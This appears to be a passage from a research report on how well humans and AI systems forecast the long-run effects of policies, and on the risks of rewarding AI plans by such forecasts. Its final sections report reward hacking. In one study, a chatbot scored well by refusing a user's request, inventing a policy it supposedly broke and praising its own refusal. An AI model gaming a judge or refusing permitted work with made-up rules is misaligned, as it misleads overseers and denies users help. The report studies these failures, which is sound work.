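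These results are compatible, because a forecaster can rank interventions correctly and still be less accurate than someone who predicts no effect. In the invented example below, a city tries three ways of persuading households to use less water.

| Measure | Actual saving | Forecast | "No effect" | Forecast × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Home visits | 1% | 5% | 0% | 1.5% |
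| Higher prices | 3% | 8% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Average squared error | | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The forecaster ranks the measures perfectly but has five times the error of the no-effect rule. Multiplying every forecast by 0.3 removes nearly all the error without changing the order. *Forecasting Social Science* recommends shrinking forecasts in a similar way and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models predicted the effects of economic interventions substantially better than the no-effect rule did.

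A council needs the correction to decide whether any of the three measures is worth the cost. It can pick the best one without the correction, unless forecasters exaggerate the effects of some types of measure more than others. Finding the right multiplier requires past forecasts with known results, which are scarce for effects ten years away.

### Choosing the better of two policies

Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether experts can predict which of two policies will have the larger effect. The study used 9,295 forecasts by 863 academic experts, mostly economists, about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The trials covered policies including psychotherapy, job training and wage subsidies. Otis compared the experts' predictions with the trial results for 161 pairs of policies.

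Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Otis then repeatedly drew random groups from the experts and averaged each group's forecasts. Groups of ten chose the better policy about 82% of the time, and groups of 30 chose it 86% of the time. When Otis kept only the pairs whose measured effects clearly differed, these figures rose to 88% and 92%.

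One of the trials compared two ways of encouraging people in Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A payment of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by just over four percentage points, while information about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness raised it by 0.7 points, which could have been due to chance. Only 55% of experts predicted that the payment would work better, but groups of ten experts were right 95% of the time.

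A simple vote would not have achieved this. If each expert has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of ten is right only about 62% of the time. The averages must have kept information that a vote would have discarded, probably because the experts who preferred the payment expected a larger difference than those who didn't. A developer who combines several judges should therefore ask them which plan is better and by how much.

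Larger groups help only if the average opinion is right because, as Otis explained, adding more experts when they favour the worse policy on average makes the group more reliably wrong. Accuracy also varied considerably among the trials. Individual experts did quite well at comparing psychotherapy with cash payments in rural Kenya, but were right only about half the time about messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. The 161 pairs are also less evidence than they seem, because many pairs from the same trial share a policy.

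These results show that experts can often rank policies by their effects, as a judge of plans must. However, the effects of a vaccination campaign appear within weeks or months, while a council choosing between a reservoir and pipe repairs has to compare effects many years away.

### Forecasting effects five to ten years later

Testing long-range impact forecasts normally takes years. Bernard avoided most of the wait by using trials that had started years earlier and would soon have long-run results. He explained on Manifund that only early results were available, typically from two years after each trial began. A forecast of the effect in year ten was therefore roughly an eight-year forecast, but he could score it within months.

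In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that each measured effects at least five years after starting. Participants predicted both short-run and long-run effects. Academics and experienced forecasters were more accurate than the general public, and averaging forecasts improved accuracy. But neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks.

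The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants extra information, such as advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or a description of the place where it ran. They found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy. A longer briefing on a plan may therefore help a judge less than a developer would expect, though an engineer could learn much more by inspecting the city's pipes than participants could from a short description of a programme.

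Participants gave probabilities for a range of possible effects. When Bernard scored the whole range, experienced forecasters were more accurate than academics, partly because they were less overconfident, although every group was overconfident. He found no significant difference between the two groups when he scored only the central estimates. The experienced forecasters were better at judging how uncertain to be, which matters less than resolution for ranking plans. Bernard had also recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted.

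Bowen's behavioural scientists also failed to beat simple rules, in experiments that did not require them to look many years ahead, so it would be a mistake to blame the failure to beat the benchmarks on long horizons alone. People may find small effects hard to predict at any horizon.

An 11-year study in Sierra Leone shows that long-run forecasts can depend on who makes them. Starting in 2005, a government programme gave 118 randomly chosen villages about $5,000 each and six months of help deciding together how to spend it. Another 118 villages received nothing. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, compared the two groups in 2016 and asked 126 experts to predict the results. The experts disagreed widely, especially about whether the programme had changed how villages made decisions. Policymakers in Sierra Leone were consistently more optimistic than academic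 researchers and overestimated how well the programme worked, while the academics were pessimistic overall.

By 2016, the programme had raised an index of infrastructure and economic activity by 0.204 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread among villages), about two-thirds of the gain in 2009. Assuming that the 2009 gain would last in full would have overestimated the 2016 gain by about half, which is a smaller error than assuming it would disappear. However, 60 of the villages received further grants from 2010, and the gain might have faded more without those grants.

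### Predicting late effects from early ones

If researchers have early results, they can calculate a long-run prediction instead of asking people for one. The surrogate index, a method that economists proposed in 2019, combines two sets of data. The first comes from a trial that measured a programme's early effects. The second follows other people for long enough to show how the same early outcomes relate to later ones. Slides from the National Academies give a simple version with two early outcomes:

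predicted long-run effect = A₁ × B₁ + A₂ × B₂

Each A is the programme's effect on an early outcome, and each B is how much the later outcome changes with that early outcome. In the slides' example, a programme for young children improves their cognitive and non-cognitive skills, which affect their chance of being poor as adults.

Suppose the city sends advisers to randomly chosen homes to help people save water. A year later, these households own an average of 0.5 more water-saving appliances than the others, and the share that regularly check for leaks is 20 percentage points higher. Ten-year records from another city show that each such appliance goes with a saving of 10 litres a day in year ten, and regular checks with a saving of 15. The predicted effect of a visit is

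0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 litres a day

This calculation assumes that the visits affect later water use only through appliances and leak checks. If the advisers also persuaded people to replace their lawns, saving another 2 litres a day that nobody recorded, the true effect would be 10 litres and the prediction would be too low. The calculation also assumes that the other city's records apply to the visited households. People who started checking for leaks because of an adviser may give up sooner than people who started on their own, in which case the prediction would be too high.

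The first assumption is especially doubtful for policies that stay in force, which many plans include. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* argues that it cannot reasonably hold for continuing treatments, such as a medicine taken regularly, because the treatment keeps affecting the outcome directly. Similarly, a permanent rise in the price of water would still affect what households do in year ten, whatever they did in year one.

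In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index on nine trials of development programmes. They compared each programme's measured long-run effects with the effects the index predicted from early outcomes. The predictions underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, whichever statistical technique they used. An error of that size would be about a quarter of the long-run gain in infrastructure and economic activity in Sierra Leone. The researchers attribute the bias to missing early outcomes, like the lawns in the example, and to flaws in the model that links early outcomes to later ones.

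Human forecasters tend to make the opposite error, so each method could serve as a rough check on the other. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. Surrogate estimates were also more precise, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) that were on average 52% as large as those from the actual long-run results. Some researchers might therefore accept a little bias in exchange for this precision, even when they have the long-run data.

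The nine trials did not show clearly whether the bias grows with the horizon. An earlier paper by Bernard with the same title, *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, examined payments to families in Colombia whose children stayed in school. The method worked well over five years but poorly over ten, partly because researchers had recorded fewer early outcomes that could be used for the longer prediction. A developer could reduce this problem by deciding early what to measure.

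### How quickly the errors grew

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard used eight trials, including deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan and cash grants in Uganda, to estimate how the errors of the surrogate index grow over horizons of one to 20 years. He counted the horizon from the latest early result used in the prediction, so predicting the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data has a horizon of eight years. Using six years of data shortens it to four.

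Bernard first corrected the predictions for their average bias, so the remaining errors were noise. He then compared predictions of the same outcome at different horizons, much as niplav had compared early and late forecasts on the same question. The average squared error rose roughly linearly, by 0.0009 a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth in error or with growth more than three times as fast.

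Whether 0.0009 a year is slow depends on how much the effects vary. Rethink Priorities puts the variance of the true long-run effects at 0.054, which is also the squared error of someone who predicts the average effect every time. The table compares this benchmark with the error each estimate would add over 20 years.

| Estimate | Squared error added per year | Added over 20 years | Share of the benchmark's error |
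|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome compared, central estimate | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 33% |
| Same outcome compared, top of the interval | 0.0031 | 0.062 | 115% |
| All outcomes pooled, central estimate | 0.0026 | 0.052 | 96% |
| All outcomes pooled, top of the interval | 0.0058 | 0.116 | 215% |

If Bernard's preferred estimate is right, the longer horizon alone would eliminate only a third of the method's possible advantage over the benchmark in 20 years. At the top of the same interval, it would eliminate the whole advantage. The pooled estimates are probably too steep because Bernard fitted a line that starts at zero error for a horizon of zero, so errors unrelated to the horizon also make the line steeper.

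Seven of the eight trials lasted 12 years or less, so the only evidence on longer horizons comes from the Kenyan deworming trial. The data therefore can't rule out that forecasting accuracy falls faster after the first decade.

Bernard nevertheless extended the line for thousands of years to see how much weight a very distant forecast would deserve. Under his preferred estimate, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. The report's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, but these figures contradict its results table and do not follow from the stated growth in error and variance of effects. Even the corrected figures depend heavily on how quickly errors are assumed to grow. Under other assumptions, the weight could reach 10% after anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years.

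### Why the decline looks gentler than in politics or economics

Growth forecasts lose most of their advantage over the historical average within about two years, so even a rough estimate that accuracy in predicting an intervention's effects declines slowly over 20 years is surprising. Much of the difference probably comes from comparing two groups that live through the same events, which forecasts of growth or elections don't do. During the study in Sierra Leone, Ebola killed more than 4,000 people in the country. An epidemic like that could easily make a forecast of how much trade a village will have in 11 years wrong. But it affected villages with and without the programme, so errors about it partly cancel, as errors about rainfall do when a judge compares water plans.

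Errors cancel less completely when an outside event changes a programme's effect. Casey and colleagues found some evidence that the villages in the programme responded slightly better to Ebola, so the epidemic may have added a little to the programme's effect.

The outcomes in these trials also tend to change slowly. A child who stays in school longer keeps the extra education, and a family that buys a sewing machine may use it for years. Because such effects last, early measurements remain informative for longer than they do for GDP growth, which depends much more on new shocks.

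The surrogate index also uses the programme's measured early effects on the same people, whereas a judge who scores a plan on the day an AI system writes it has no early results. The slow growth in error is therefore better evidence of how well a developer could predict a plan's results in year ten after watching it for two years than of how well anyone could predict them at the start.

The choice of trials may also have made the decline look gentler. Bernard points out that researchers may be more likely to revisit programmes that had large early effects and seemed likely to have lasting ones. If so, the long-run effects of ordinary programmes could be harder to predict than these results suggest.

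Finally, a trial measures the average effect on many people or villages, so one family's bad luck hardly changes the result. But the city will build only one reservoir, so a bankrupt contractor or a fault in the rock could make the whole plan fail.

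## Whether AI forecasters see further than people

A developer who doubts that people can forecast distant effects might ask an AI system to judge plans instead. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about forecasts several years ahead, and some evidence on longer horizons is discouraging.

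### Near parity at short range

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also among the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

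The superforecasters last gave forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the forecasters had to answer many questions quickly and did not work in teams.

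Metaculus's tournaments avoid the first problem because people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. On its head-to-head score, where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026. Neither 2026 score is statistically distinguishable from zero, although four of the ten professionals beat every AI system that summer.

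AI forecasters' good results on market questions may depend heavily on human crowds' forecasts. Good Judgment notes that when ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current market forecasts, the model submitted exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters beat the market price they had received, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A judge of a new ten-year water plan would have no market price to copy.

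### How AI accuracy changes with the horizon

The Metaculus questions for spring 2026 all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench covers horizons from a week to ten years, and on its dataset questions, people and models gave a separate forecast for each horizon (*ForecastBench*, 2024). These forecasts should eventually show how quickly each group's accuracy falls. But most of the questions resolved so far have short horizons, and the announcement of parity did not report accuracy by horizon.

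Prediction markets provide some evidence over short periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,367 events and found that the models combined new information more slowly than markets as the outcome approached. This weakness matters little for judging a newly proposed plan, whose outcome is still far away.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested whether stronger models forecast better at every horizon, with more worrying results. In the study, 28 models read a report on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, and forecast quantities such as population and territory. Each forecast consisted of five possible values, with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the lowest and a 90% chance that it would fall below the highest. The score penalised the whole range for being far from the outcome.

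Stronger models tended to be more accurate at the shortest horizon, where the correlation between general capability and accuracy was 0.67, but less accurate at the longest, where it was −0.42. The same reversal appeared in forecasts of 1,339 measles seasons in US states before the vaccine, where the correlation was 0.64 two weeks ahead, about zero at eight weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks.

Stronger models seem to make this mistake because they are better at recognising accelerating growth. They raise the top of their range to follow the trend, and miss by more when the growth stops. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, stronger models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When the researchers replaced the exponential growth with steady growth but kept the sudden falls, stronger models did better again, with a correlation of 0.61.

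When forecasting prices from Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend. Its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. On yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, however, stronger models had better Brier scores. These questions only test whether a forecaster can predict if a quantity will pass a threshold, so the scores don't distinguish a forecast that is slightly too high from one that is far too high.

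These correlations compare models with each other, so they don't show that people would have done better or that the models were no better than chance. In most tests on real data, the models were given numbers without a description of what they measured, and identifying the numbers as COVID-19 cases reversed the pattern. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones may do better. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the model with the best short-range record will be the best at judging a plan whose benefits depend on years of rapid growth.

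### Predicting the effects of interventions

The most direct evidence on AI impact forecasts is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (November 2026). Before running a trial, economists often publish a plan describing the intervention and what they will measure. Vivalt gave such plans to six language models without internet access and asked them to predict the effects. The trial results first became public in 2026, after each model's reported knowledge cutoff.

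The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers released since May, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The table gives average squared errors for the same period. The last column removes the error caused by chance in the trials' results, using the 19 papers for which this was possible.

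| Forecast | Average squared error | After removing chance in the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than the no-effect rule's and 39% lower than that of the other papers' average. Many human forecasters in earlier studies struggled to beat such simple rules. The other four models scored 0.023 or 0.024, so most of the improvement came before the newest generation.

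The models also estimated their uncertainty well. For five of the six, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a council could use the width of the ranges to identify the plans whose effects are hardest to predict.

Two studies, of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and nursing-home admissions in the United States, supplied 594 of Astra's 862 questions. Vivalt limited their influence by giving each paper equal weight when averaging squared errors. The two studies' plans also included findings from small pilots, which may have made the results easier to predict. When Vivalt excluded all papers with pilot findings, Astra's squared error was still about half that of the no-effect rule.

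Vivalt did not collect human forecasts on the same questions, so the study can't show that the models beat experts. It also doesn't separate effects by length of follow-up. The papers range from survey experiments, which can measure effects immediately, to a two-year trial of AI tutoring in schools. The low average error is therefore little evidence of how well the models would predict effects ten years away.

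A trial plan also specifies exactly what the researchers will compare, which a city's choices rarely do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

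Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead a judge, for example if councils build reservoirs mainly when they expect droughts. Forecasting the outcome separately for many combinations of background conditions, such as rainfall and population growth, might solve this. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

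### Why multi-year skill is hard to show

A model released in November 2026 can't have a five-year forecasting record until November 2031, by which time developers will probably have replaced it many times. Testing it on past events would be faster, but its training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on text from 2025 may "predict" the 2020 drought by recalling it. Instructions to ignore that information aren't guaranteed to work, and an internet search can return articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* casts doubt on several claims that AI systems beat superforecasters, since those claims rely on questions that had already resolved and many of the papers report problems with leaked information.

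Answers can easily leak before a paper comes out. In screening papers, Vivalt found that some findings had already appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or news reports, and excluded those papers. Models recalled some results from the excluded papers but reported recalling none from the rest.

Even with careful screening, the forecast horizon in a clean test can't be longer than the time since the model's training data ended. For Astra, whose reported cutoff was the end of April 2026, that was less than seven months when Vivalt's paper appeared. A clean test of a ten-year forecast would currently require a model trained on nothing from after 2016. Such a model would probably be much weaker than the one a developer wanted to use as a judge.

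Simulated worlds avoid both the wait and the leaks. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times up to turn 210. The share of replays in which an event happens gives a close estimate of its true probability. If an event happens in 700 of the 1,000 replays, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.04 is due to forecasting error and the rest to chance.

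An earlier paper, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), ran pairs of games, one with an intervention and one without, so it could directly score forecasts of the intervention's impact. But it describes these comparisons as demonstrations and warns that skill in a simplified game with fixed rules may not carry over to worlds where people adapt.

Researchers can also check long-range forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did this for forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which someone with contradictory probabilities may accept. The average measure of inconsistency hardly changed with the horizon, at 0.0080 for two years, 0.0070 for five and 0.0077 for ten. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Someone who gives every ten-year plan the same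 chance of success may never contradict themselves, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between plans.

### AI systems as judges of other AI systems' work

An AI judge can have biases that forecasting tests don't detect. Language models that grade written work tend to favour their own output. If the same preference applies to water plans, a model may choose its own proposal over a better one from the city's engineers, even if it can forecast rainfall and migration well.

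Using a different model as the judge might reduce this favouritism, but the two models may still share mistaken beliefs. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) that year, but it solved one within months.

Shared errors also make it harder to improve AI judgements by averaging. When Vivalt sent the models the same requests twice, the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.97 on average. Asking one model ten times would therefore remove much less error than asking ten experts who make different mistakes. Adding more systems doesn't always help either. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten.

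### What better reasoning can improve

An AI judge should be able to avoid some human errors fairly easily. It can look up base rates, compound yearly risks correctly and adjust for past overconfidence. It could also read every inspection report on the city's pipes, which might reveal information that people had missed.

How much further ahead this would let it forecast depends on the subject. Suppose a person uses information about the present badly and captures only half of the variance that the best possible forecast would. If the quantity returns to its average, with a correlation of ρ from one year to the next, a perfect AI judge would match the person's accuracy at a horizon that is longer by

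extra years = ln 2 ÷ (−2 ln ρ)

| Quantity | Correlation between years | Extra horizon |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.4 | 0.4 years |
| A slower-changing quantity | 0.8 | 1.6 years |
| Aquifer level | 0.95 | 6.8 years |

In each case the AI judge explains twice as much of the variance as the person at the same horizon, but for the river this extends the forecast by less than five months. Finding new predictors could extend it further, although in chaotic systems even much better measurements add little range. Even a perfect reasoner can't know things that haven't been decided yet, such as whether a council elected in year six will cancel the project. The gain in range is largest for slow-moving quantities like the aquifer, which people can already forecast furthest ahead.

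## What happens when a weak forecast is used as a reward

A judge, whether human or AI, will make large errors when forecasting distant effects. When a developer rewards the plans the judge scores highest, some will be there because they are good and others because the judge overrated them. If the errors are random, we can calculate how much of the winning score reflects the plan's quality.

### The best of a hundred plans

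Suppose the city's AI system drafts n water plans and the judge scores each one. A plan's true value is how much better or worse it would turn out than the average plan, and its score is that true value plus a random error. True values and errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve. The judge's accuracy is the correlation r between scores and true values, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses.

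It is convenient to measure everything in standard deviations of true value. The scores vary more than the true values because they also contain errors, and their standard deviation is 1/r. If E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, the winning plan has

expected score = E(n) ÷ r

True value accounts for a share r² of the variance in scores, so among plans with the same score, the average true value is r² times that score. The winner therefore has

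expected true value = r² × E(n) ÷ r = r × E(n)

According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. E(100) is half of this, about 2.5. The table applies the formulas to the best of 100 plans.

| Judge's correlation r | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Share of the score that is real |
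|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 0.36 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 4% |

The winning plan looks better when the judge is weaker. If the standard deviation of true value is $10 million, the judge with a correlation of 0.8 tells the council that the winning plan will be $31 million better than average, and it turns out to be $20 million better. The judge with a correlation of 0.2 predicts $125 million, and the plan it picks turns out to be only $5 million better.

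These correlations are within the range that researchers have measured. The experts' average forecast in *Predicting Experimental Results* correlated at 0.77 with the results. Specialists in Tetlock's original project predicted about 13% of the variation in outcomes at long range, a correlation of roughly 0.36, although those were state forecasts.

Choosing a plan by a forecast that has only a 0.2 correlation with outcomes is still better than choosing at random. The highest-scoring plan would turn out better than the average plan about 70% of the time, and choosing it has no added downside if the city has to pick a plan anyway. The main danger at this stage is that the council takes the score at face value.

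Drafting more plans helps much less than using a better judge, because E(n) grows very slowly. With a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the winner's true value from 0.50 to 0.65, while its score rises from 12.5 to 16.2. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would get a slightly higher true value from only three plans.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. An unbiased judge overrates some plans and underrates others, and the overrated ones are more likely to be picked.

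In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With 30 such options, it would be about 2.0.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then often chosen for its value rather than for an error in its favor. But Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged that it shrinks more slowly than their original paper reported, after a consultant pointed out an error. When the true values were one standard deviation of the error apart, the chooser picked the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment was 0.54 instead of 0.22. A council can therefore choose the best option and still get much less than the judge predicted.

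Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. In the model of the 100 plans, this means multiplying every score by r². The score of 3.1 becomes 3.1 × 0.64 = 2.0, and the score of 12.5 becomes 12.5 × 0.04 = 0.5, which are the true values in the table. The multiplier of 0.3 in the earlier household water example made the same kind of correction.

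This correction is for judges who report their raw estimates or are overconfident, as most forecasters studied have been. A perfectly calibrated judge would not need it, because they would already account for how little anyone can predict about year ten and give every plan a forecast close to the average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. At each step, a language model proposed four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the models chose using 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was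 1 to 5 points.

Hu and Tang could estimate the true gains by testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A developer can't run this test on newly written ten-year plans because the answers aren't available yet.

### Adding near and far effects

Multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number doesn't change which plan ranks first. But a judge is usually more accurate about a plan's first two years than about its tenth, so the scores for those two periods need different multipliers, and that can change which plan ranks first.

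Suppose each water plan has near and far effects that are independent, both with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the actual near effects and 0.2 with the actual far effects. The near scores then have a standard deviation of 1.25 and the far scores 5. If the developer adds the two scores, the far scores account for 94% of the variance in the total (25 out of 26.56), and almost all of that is error.

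The correct total discounts each part separately:

corrected score = 0.64 × near score + 0.04 × far score

The table shows the expected true value of the plan chosen from 100 by each of three methods. The last column repeats the calculation assuming far effects vary five times as much as near ones.

| How the developer chooses | Near value | Far value | Total | Total if far effects vary five times as much |
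|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 2.60 |
| Near score only | 2.01 | 0.00 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Corrected total | 1.95 | 0.12 | 2.07 | 3.21 |

When near and far effects vary equally, the raw total does less than half as well as ignoring the far effects. The judge knows something about year ten, but without a discount, the errors in that forecast outweigh the much better information about the first two years. If the raw total were used for training, the reward would likewise mostly reflect errors about year ten.

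However, developers should not always ignore distant effects. When far effects vary five times as much as near ones, ignoring them loses more than a third of the available value, and even the raw total does better. The influence each forecast should have on the choice depends on its correlation with the true effects multiplied by the spread of those effects. Here that is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for the far effects and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the near ones, so the far effects should count slightly more, even though their forecasts are much weaker. The discount reflects only the judge's uncertainty, and does not imply that water in year ten is worth less than water today.

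*Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) analyses a similar choice between helping people soon and helping them in the distant future. In Webb's model, a decision-maker receives signals about each option's value, and these signals get noisier further into the future. If predictability falls quickly enough, the long-term effects "wash out" and the near-term effects determine the choice.

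Rethink Priorities used this model to calculate how much weight to give distant effects. The weight on a signal is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise, which equals r². With Bernard's preferred estimate of how the noise grows, a forecast 20 years ahead would get a weight of 75%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. At the top of his confidence interval, the weight would be 47%. Both are far above the 4% in the example. But Bernard's forecasts started from a programme's measured early effects, and his calculation counts only the error added by the longer horizon.

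### When training finds the judge's weak points

So far the errors have been random. If they differed every time, training on thousands of plans would average them out, and they would slow the system's learning without pushing it in the wrong direction. Real judges also make consistent errors, which a system can learn to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into the true reward, bias and random noise. It defines reward hacking as training in which the bias grows while the true reward stays level or falls.

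Judges of distant effects probably have biases of this kind. At longer horizons, human forecasters overestimated how many events would happen and how much the economy would grow, and stronger AI models tended to assume that accelerating growth would continue. Vivalt found that AI models give almost the same forecasts when asked twice, so their errors repeat.

For example, suppose a plan's budget covers either early pipe repairs or a desalination plant that is supposed to open in year eight. The repairs are worth 1 point, and the judge scores them correctly. The plant is worth nothing, because the city will probably never finish it, but the judge gives it 3 points. Replacing the repairs with the plant raises the score by 2 and lowers the true value by 1. Some of the system's drafts will happen to include the plant. Those drafts will get higher rewards, so training will make similar drafts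 more common, even if the system does not understand the judge or intend to deceive anyone.

A developer who trained a new system every three months would train 40 of them before seeing the results of the first ten-year plan. If the same judge scored their plans, each system could learn that promises about year eight receive high rewards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how reliable judges remain when a system trains against them. They treated one large language model as the "gold standard" and had it grade answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller models to imitate its grades and used them as judges to train chatbots. Some of these judges graded each answer immediately, while others reasoned about it first.

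When chatbots trained against the judges that graded immediately, their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from the gold-standard judge began to fall. Chatbots trained against the reasoning judges scored well with the gold standard too, but one of them did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. This worked even though the researchers had put a rule against such tactics in the gold-standard judge's instructions. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test of creative writing, where the chatbot, a small model with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time.

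Before this training, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold standard about equally well, so their accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how they would perform once a system was training against them. A good Brier score on past questions may be an equally poor guide, because nobody wrote those questions to exploit the forecaster. Anyone who read the chatbot's answers in this experiment could see the trick, but an exaggerated claim about the city's water demand in year ten would be much harder to spot.

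Liang and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in their study of shopping chatbots. People's first ratings correlated with how well the purchase served them when they used a chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. In the selection model's terms, training against a judge can lower r. If it does, a discount based on the judge's record from before the training would be too small.

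*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives evidence that an imperfect automated reward can do harm. In one of its experiments with models that handle images and text, the training reward rose steadily while independently judged quality fell. The random-error model can't produce this result, because any correlation above zero makes the winner better than average.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) also provides some evidence from plans that people carried out. Expert reviewers scored research proposals by people and by an AI system, and 43 researchers then each spent about 100 hours carrying out one proposal. Other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or the AI. The average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 out of 10 for the AI proposals but barely changed for the human proposals,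 from 4.83 to 4.78. In most cases, scores before and after the proposals were carried out were only weakly correlated.

Random errors would mostly have cancelled out across the 24 AI proposals, so the reviewers had probably overrated something those proposals had in common. The sample was small, and chance could explain the final difference between AI and human projects, but the difference in how far the scores fell was statistically significant. These projects took at most three months, and the AI system had not been trained on the reviewers' scores.

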